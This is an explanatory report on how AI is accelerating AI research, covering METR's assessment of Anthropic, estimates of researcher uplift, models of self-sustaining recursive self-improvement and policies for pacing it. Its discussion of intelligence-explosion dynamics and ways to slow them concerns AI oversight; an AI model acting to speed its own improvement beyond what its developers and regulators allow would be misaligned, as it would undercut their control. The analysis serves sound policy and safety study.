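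A newer study design compares two AI models instead of asking people to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to speed up a fine-tuning script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. This is the gain over Opus 4.6, so the gain over no AI is larger if Opus 4.6 also helped. But the result comes from a pilot with one well-defined task, the kind agents do best.

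### How much research does AI lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic began to publish a more direct measure, the share of its AI research and development that AI performs itself. According to the headline of IT之家's report, Claude led 26% of internal research and development work. If this is the same AI-driven work that used 12% of research compute, AI-led projects used about 40% as much compute per unit of work as the rest. One possible reason is that people direct the largest experiments themselves.

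A rising share of AI-led work doesn't translate directly into faster progress. Claude could lead a quarter of the work because it has taken over routine projects, or because it has taken on projects that nobody had time for. Researchers also still seem to have better judgement than the models when they are on the right track. Anthropic tested the models at 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, in addition to the 129 when the researcher had taken a detour. The grader preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of the 127 cases.

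### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model usage. METR couldn't freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

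The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent rate relative to earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9x |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5x to 2.8x |
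| Range of estimates under other reasonable choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. The interval reflects only the uncertainty within one method. Other choices give estimates as low as 1.1x, which would mean almost no acceleration, so the public data alone doesn't establish how much progress accelerated.

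METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look too fast. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores are a poor guide to real progress. The index covers well-specified tasks whose answers a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work could be slower.

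Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise steady pace. Adding Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7x, which the company had recently published, to 1.9x. The result surprised some specialists, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

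Anthropic's earlier public account was more cautious than its private one. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

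Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 as a threshold. The company must treat AI as having "dramatically accelerated" progress if capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

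### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. AI still couldn't make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that it might soon be able to.

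Growth can speed up for reasons other than AI-led research. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because developers began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they raised the earlier rate too. They can't easily explain a doubling after October 2025, though later improvements in reinforcement learning might explain part of it.

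Outsiders can't check METR's 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had seen estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not publish any of them.

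METR also disclosed weaknesses in the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they would if the data were published, though these problems don't show that the estimate is wrong.

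### From doubled progress to labour uplift

If AI doubles overall progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much by working backwards through the inputs. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

The first step is from capability to recipes. Effective compute is training compute times the compute multiplier from better recipes, so in logarithmic terms the two growth rates add. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from recipes, and suppose training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If m is how much faster compute multipliers must grow to double overall progress, then

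sm + (1 − s) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s.

When s is two-thirds, m is 2.5, and when s is one-half, m is 3. These values match Cotra's estimate of 2.5x to 3x, which she widens to 2x to 3x because the size of the speedup and how much of it is due to AI are uncertain.

The second step is to estimate the labour uplift from how much faster recipes are improving. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. If experimental compute stays on its previous trend, research speeds up by the square root of the labour uplift, so an m-fold speedup requires an uplift of m². Speedups of 2x to 3x therefore give the range of 4x to 9x.

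The answer depends heavily on how much labour contributes to overall progress. Redwood Research's preferred exponent for labour is 0.55, but it also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table gives the labour uplift needed to double overall progress, which is 2^(1/exponent).

| Exponent on labour | If recipes gave two-thirds of earlier progress | If recipes gave half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21x | 39x |
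| 0.5 | 6.3x | 9x |
| 0.55 | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| 0.7 | 3.7x | 4.8x |

In the document that accompanied Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take about ten times the productivity uplift it observed, or about 40x if that uplift was 4x. Only the most compute-heavy case in the table requires an uplift close to 40x. If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the rate of progress, either labour matters more than Anthropic assumed or its researchers have become far more productive since the spring.

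Cotra then raises the estimate, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose the labour needed for each new gain doubles every time recipes become 16x as efficient, and hiring doubles the workforce every two years. If recipes improve 4x a year, hiring just keeps up. If they improve 16x a year, which is twice the rate in logarithmic terms, the labour needed doubles every year. Hiring increases the workforce by only 1.4x a year, so the uplift from AI must also grow by 1.4x a year to maintain the new pace. An initial uplift of 6.3x would need to be 8.9x a year later.

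Cotra's tentative estimate for November is about 10x, and she notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x. Their reports only weakly support her estimate, since people have overestimated such gains before. The calculation also assumes that points on the capability index measure the logarithm of effective compute. If recent models gained points for another reason, such as closer tuning to benchmarks, the implied uplift would be too high.

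### Tadepalli's reply

The calculation so far assumes that experimental compute stayed on its earlier trend, but a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Karthik Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably did so, and that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

In the Cobb-Douglas formula with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, the benefit of one more unit of compute is proportional to (L/E)^0.55, where L is labour and E is experimental compute. If AI multiplies L by 4, an extra experiment becomes more valuable. If compute costs the same per unit however much the company uses, it should keep adding compute until the ratio returns to its old value, which means multiplying E by 4 too. Research then speeds up by

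4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4.

In logarithmic terms, AI directly contributes 55% of this and compute contributes 45%. Dividing the 80% that METR credits to AI in the same proportions gives 44% to AI directly and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for other causes. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, gives the same figures.

The assumption about cost is the weak point, and Tadepalli admits it is probably false. A company can buy more chips, but suppliers can deliver only so many at once. Beyond that, it must take chips from final training runs or paying customers. If each extra unit of compute costs more than the last, the company adds less compute and AI's direct share rises. The table extends the calculation to rising costs. Its second column assumes a labour uplift of 4x, but the shares are the same for any uplift.

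| Cost of one more unit after each doubling of compute | Growth in experimental compute | AI's share of the acceleration | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0x | 44% | 36% |
| 1.5x as high | 2.0x | 57% | 23% |
| 2x as high | 1.6x | 62% | 18% |
| 2.5x as high | 1.5x | 64% | 16% |
| 4x as high | 1.3x | 68% | 12% |

Barlark reports Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share reaches 80% only if costs rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. That appears to describe the split between AI and compute alone. If other causes still account for 20% of the whole, a 2.5-fold rise puts AI's share at 64%, and it reaches METR's 80% only if experimental compute doesn't respond at all. The claim that AI's share is below half holds only if costs are nearly constant, since even a modest rise puts it back above half. The broader claim that extra compute contributed is much safer.

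Some evidence suggests that experiments did expand. One researcher quoted in METR's report said that only ideas and compute, not code, now held them back, and another described trying ten ideas at once. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration but, on Tadepalli's reading, not experimental compute. However, experimental compute was probably already growing quickly before October 2025, so it can explain an acceleration only if it then grew faster than that trend. Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would show whether it did.

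METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. Without AI, Anthropic would have had little reason to buy the extra experiments, so AI is the underlying cause of their effect as well as of its own direct effect. But if a government capped experimental compute, the company would keep only the direct effect, which is why Tadepalli thinks the result favours rules that restrict such compute. If the uplift is 2.5x and compute grows to match, research speeds up 2.5-fold, enough to double overall progress if recipes previously accounted for two-thirds of it. Without extra compute, the same uplift speeds up research by 2.5^0.55, or 1.66x, and overall progress by only about 1.4x.

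The same example changes Cotra's result. If experimental compute grew in step with labour, doubling progress at the outset required an uplift of 2.5x to 3x rather than 6x to 9x. The lower range is consistent with Anthropic's view that the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4x, and it depends less on the accuracy of the 12x that staff now report.

### Other laboratories and the parts of the recipe

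METR described its access to Anthropic's data as "unprecedented", so it had no earlier outside study of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or a Chinese laboratory for comparison. Its 1.4x figure for all developers includes those laboratories' models but doesn't show how much AI contributed. Mowshowitz considers METR's findings consistent with OpenAI's own statements about its progress, but this is weaker evidence than a measured rate. Google DeepMind has disclosed that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and DeepSeek has disclosed that an agent built practice environments for its V3.2 model. Neither disclosure shows how much faster the laboratory as a whole has become.

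None of these figures separates the gains due to better data, better architectures and better tuning. METR saw metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, but its public report doesn't include an acceleration figure for either stage. The published experiments with agents can't supply the missing figures, because most of their gains at larger sizes were only a few percent.

Many small gains could still add up to the acceleration that METR found. Suppose better training recipes previously cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year. If compute multipliers now grow 2.5 times as fast, the yearly factor is 3^2.5, or about 16, which is 5.2 times the old one. To make up the difference, a laboratory would need about 34 extra independent gains of 5% a year, or one every 11 days. A large company with thousands of agents might manage that, but it would have to confirm each gain at scale,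 and the gains would have to overlap less than the ones that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

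## Could better recipes keep progress accelerating if compute stopped growing?

With a fixed stock of chips, better recipes could keep progress accelerating only if each improvement made AI enough better at research to bring the next one sooner. This feedback doesn't seem strong enough yet, and one rough calibration puts it at a little over half the required strength. But it is getting stronger, and under a higher estimate of past progress it would already be strong enough.

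A better recipe produces a more capable model from the same compute. That model does more of the research, which leads to an even better recipe. But the easy improvements run out, so each new gain takes more effort than the last. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

People often call this loop recursive self-improvement. METR (2026) notes that some writers use the term for any feedback, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which capabilities improve ever faster without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute.

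### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

r × u × c > 1.

- r is the return to research. If research effort grows by 1%, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows by r%. To estimate it, researchers divide the yearly growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Effort combines staff, experimental compute and inference compute, each weighted by its share of spending.
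- u is the response of research effort to capability. It is the proportional rise in effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the hardest of the three to measure.
- c is the response of capability to efficiency. It is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.72.

The condition follows from a standard equation for research, in which efficiency, A, grows at a rate proportional to

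R^λ / A^β.

R is research effort, λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. At a steady pace the two effects cancel, so r equals λ/β. If nobody adds staff or chips, R rises only because models improve, in proportion to A^(uc). The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λuc − β), so it rises with A only if λuc is greater than β. This is the same condition as above.

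### How close is the loop to that point?

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. They get c = 6.5 from how index scores rise with training compute, assuming that a recipe twice as efficient helps as much as twice the compute. Doubling efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points. The condition holds if u is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more index point, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to make research about 15% more productive.

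They estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which is about what 16 compounding gains of 9% would produce.

Suppose λ and β are both 1. Doubling efficiency then raises research effort by about 48%, but keeping up the old pace takes twice the effort. Progress therefore slows to about 74% of its previous rate, though it would slow more without the loop.

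The 9% figure is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold uplift an overestimate, and research also needs experiments, which don't increase in proportion when staff work faster. Using the labour exponent of 0.55 from earlier sections, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point.

The 15% is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast recipes improved in the past. The table gives the result for other estimates of that speed.

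| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research (r) | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1x (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3x (Ho's 2024 estimate) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10x (Ho's best guess for all training) | 2.1 | 7% |

If Ho's higher figure is right, 9% would already be enough.

Research is also responding more strongly to gains in AI capability. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cotra's tentative estimate of a tenfold labour uplift in November, up from fourfold in March, would imply that research gains more than 15% per point of capability, unless Anthropic's best model gained over six points in that time. If labour counts for only 0.55 of research effort, that threshold falls to about three points. In METR's note, two of the paper's authors call the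 calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Growth spurts

A loop that meets the condition today may fail it later, because none of the three terms has to stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training depends on two processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and A is the efficiency of the whole. Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 1 and AI can improve only A₂.

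| A₂ | A | Gain in overall efficiency | Effect on A of a further 1% rise in A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1x | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33x | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.82x | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.98x | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 2x | None |

Even unlimited improvement of the second process only doubles the whole, just as a much faster kernel saves little training time. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI also starts to improve the first process. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and least where checking takes a lot of resources, such as designing new architectures.

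A spurt in progress could also be narrow. Models might become much better at the measurable optimisation that speeds up research, but not at other work. Recipes would then improve faster and faster without a similar speed-up in how useful the models are to everyone else.

Whether progress keeps accelerating also depends on how long each round takes. Suppose the first round doubles efficiency in 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Any number of doublings then fits into 24 months, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite by then. But if developers need at least two months to train and test each model, the rounds take 12, 6 and 3 months, then two months each. From that point, efficiency grows at a constant 64-fold a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time per round quickly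 approaches zero.

### Two models of a software-driven acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expect a stronger loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can already do all AI research and hardware stays fixed. A lab could then run far more automated researchers than it has human ones, and halving the compute needed to run each one would double their number. Research effort would grow at least as fast as efficiency, so u × c would be at least 1 and the condition would reduce to r > 1.

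Their argument depends on how fast efficiency has improved. Ho's 2024 estimate, a doubling about every eight months, leaves out post-training. Another estimate, that the amount of text a dollar buys at a given quality doubles about every 3.6 months, includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settle on a doubling time of about six months, or a fourfold improvement each year. If research staff grows 2.4-fold a year, roughly the recent rate at leading laboratories, r is ln 4 / ln 2.4, or about 1.6.

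*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as many tasks that complement one another, some of which people must still do. In this model, progress accelerates only if efficiency (how much work a chip does on the tasks AI can handle) and capability (the share of tasks AI can handle) both improve fast enough.

Neither getting more work from each chip nor teaching AI new tasks is enough alone to keep progress accelerating. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research at most 5.9-fold under Tadepalli's baseline, because people have to do the other half. If AI learns new tasks but each chip does no more work, the laboratory only divides the same chips among more tasks.

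Each kind of progress has its own return, and both returns must exceed one:

- The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research labour. The baseline is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, in natural logarithms per year.
- The capability return comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part due to growing compute, Tadepalli gets a baseline return of 3.45.

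Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker side in 80%. The 49% depends on how Tadepalli chose the ranges, so it is not a probability.

Much of the difference between the two models comes from their assumptions about people. Eth and Davidson start when no human tasks remain, so people can't be a bottleneck. Efficiency also improves 4x a year in their model, compared with about 2.5x in Tadepalli's. Tadepalli's figure pools four estimates that vary widely. The estimate based on the falling price of running models would give an efficiency return of 1.36, while the one that counts only the gains Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale would give about 0.10. The lower figure is especially relevant here because a laboratory with fixed compute couldn't rely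 on gains that appear only in larger runs.

The models also differ in how they handle experiments. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once and that training a new generation takes months. They argue that better algorithms will speed up both experiments and training, as they have before. Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute, so the 49% does not reflect this limit. Tadepalli also leaves out any acceleration from AI with better research judgement than any person, and this second omission could make the model too pessimistic.

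### Lambert's and Naam's objections

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential, because losses and repetition grow as developers add agents and compute. Agents are good at improving one number, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that the last 1–3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty of post-training. Running more agents in parallel also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, few people can make use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of tasks for 300 every day. Lambert also expects people to keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute.

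The first objection fits the evidence from PostTrainBench and the speedrun, but it is weaker where researchers give agents several targets. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this, and their agents' methods carried over to larger models. The second objection is about a person assigning the work, but agents can divide it among themselves, as the 16 that designed CFDN did. Agents that all run on the same model may still suggest similar ideas. By September, *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) described laboratories that run thousands of agents at once, "fairly productively". The third objection is about what companies choose to allow, and competition may lead them to allow more.

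In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam uses the condition from Cunningham and colleagues but estimates a much weaker loop, which would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the other two terms stay as they were, each index point adds only 1.5–3% to research effort, or a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 over 16 points. Greenblatt's guess of a 1.55x serial uplift from Mythos Preview falls within that range, so Naam's figure is plausible for early 2026.

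Naam also saw no sign of acceleration. A month later, METR concluded that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. OpenAI has since published a graph of its pretraining loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) interprets the graph as showing a "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so. These findings weaken Naam's argument, but they don't show that the loop could run on fixed compute, because both companies were adding chips throughout.

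Benchmarks may also overstate how fast AI is improving at real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Tadepalli's model depends on the horizon's growth rate rather than its length, but Naam finds that OpenAI's real horizon also grew more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October. In the model's baseline, the capability return stays at or above one as long as horizon growth is at least 29% of the benchmark rate.

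People who expect a fast acceleration accept some of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result. The disagreement is largely about how soon developers will fix such weaknesses.

### Which kind of compute would run short?

If the supply of chips stopped growing, compute for experiments would be an obvious bottleneck, though the evidence on how far research effort can replace experiments is inconclusive. A freeze would also stop final training runs from growing, which would help because a test at a tenth of their size would no longer need more compute each year.

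The limit on final runs could be harder to escape. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability and T is training compute, both in suitable units. Better algorithms help as long as A is below T. Once A passes T, capability stays at T², however good the algorithms become. But developers may have found so many improvements that favour large runs because they expected to build large runs. With a fixed budget, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work at their current size.

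Research agents need inference compute, which comes from the same stock of chips. OpenAI's 100-fold rise can't continue for long, because a share that has passed 1% can't grow 100-fold again. Making models cheaper to run would let a laboratory run more agents on the same chips, but more agents help only if they keep finding improvements. In METR's speedrun test, the gains largely levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

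Data could also run short once filtering the same web pages stops helping. Models can keep writing practice tasks, but mostly ones that a program can check, so progress could become even more concentrated in narrow skills.

In practice, revenue from better AI would probably pay for more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker. The chip could earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and the profits could buy more chips.

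Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their condition. The software loop's strength is about 0.56 with u at 9%, so other loops would have to supply the remaining 0.44. Training compute alone could supply that if a company's budget rose by about 7% for each index point and its investment in compute rose in proportion. This loop is slower than the software loop because it requires building factories, power supplies and data centres. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

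### Slowing the loop on purpose

Limits on research compute would slow both experiments and the agents that run them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, have auditors check the figures, and move compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. If experimental compute fell by the same proportion, research would run at 58% of its old pace under the Cobb-Douglas formula, and at 48% with the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

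Tadepalli would target efficiency instead, because it is probably the weaker side of the loop. In the baseline, lowering the efficiency return by about 6% is enough to prevent self-sustaining acceleration. A regulator would find a limit on efficiency hard to enforce, since researchers don't yet agree on how fast efficiency is improving. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits on how well models may predict text in pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think this would help, but they also think developers could game the measure.

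Postponing a single training run does much less. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

This is likely because the delay holds up one run and doesn't affect most research. Anthropic's staff and agents can keep running smaller experiments with existing models, and the postponed run can use whatever they find. Other companies carry on as before. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, working without it for six weeks (42 days) loses 42 × (1 − 1/1.06), or about 2.4 days of progress.

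Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are longer than the waits, probably because the rule applies to every new model. They are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.
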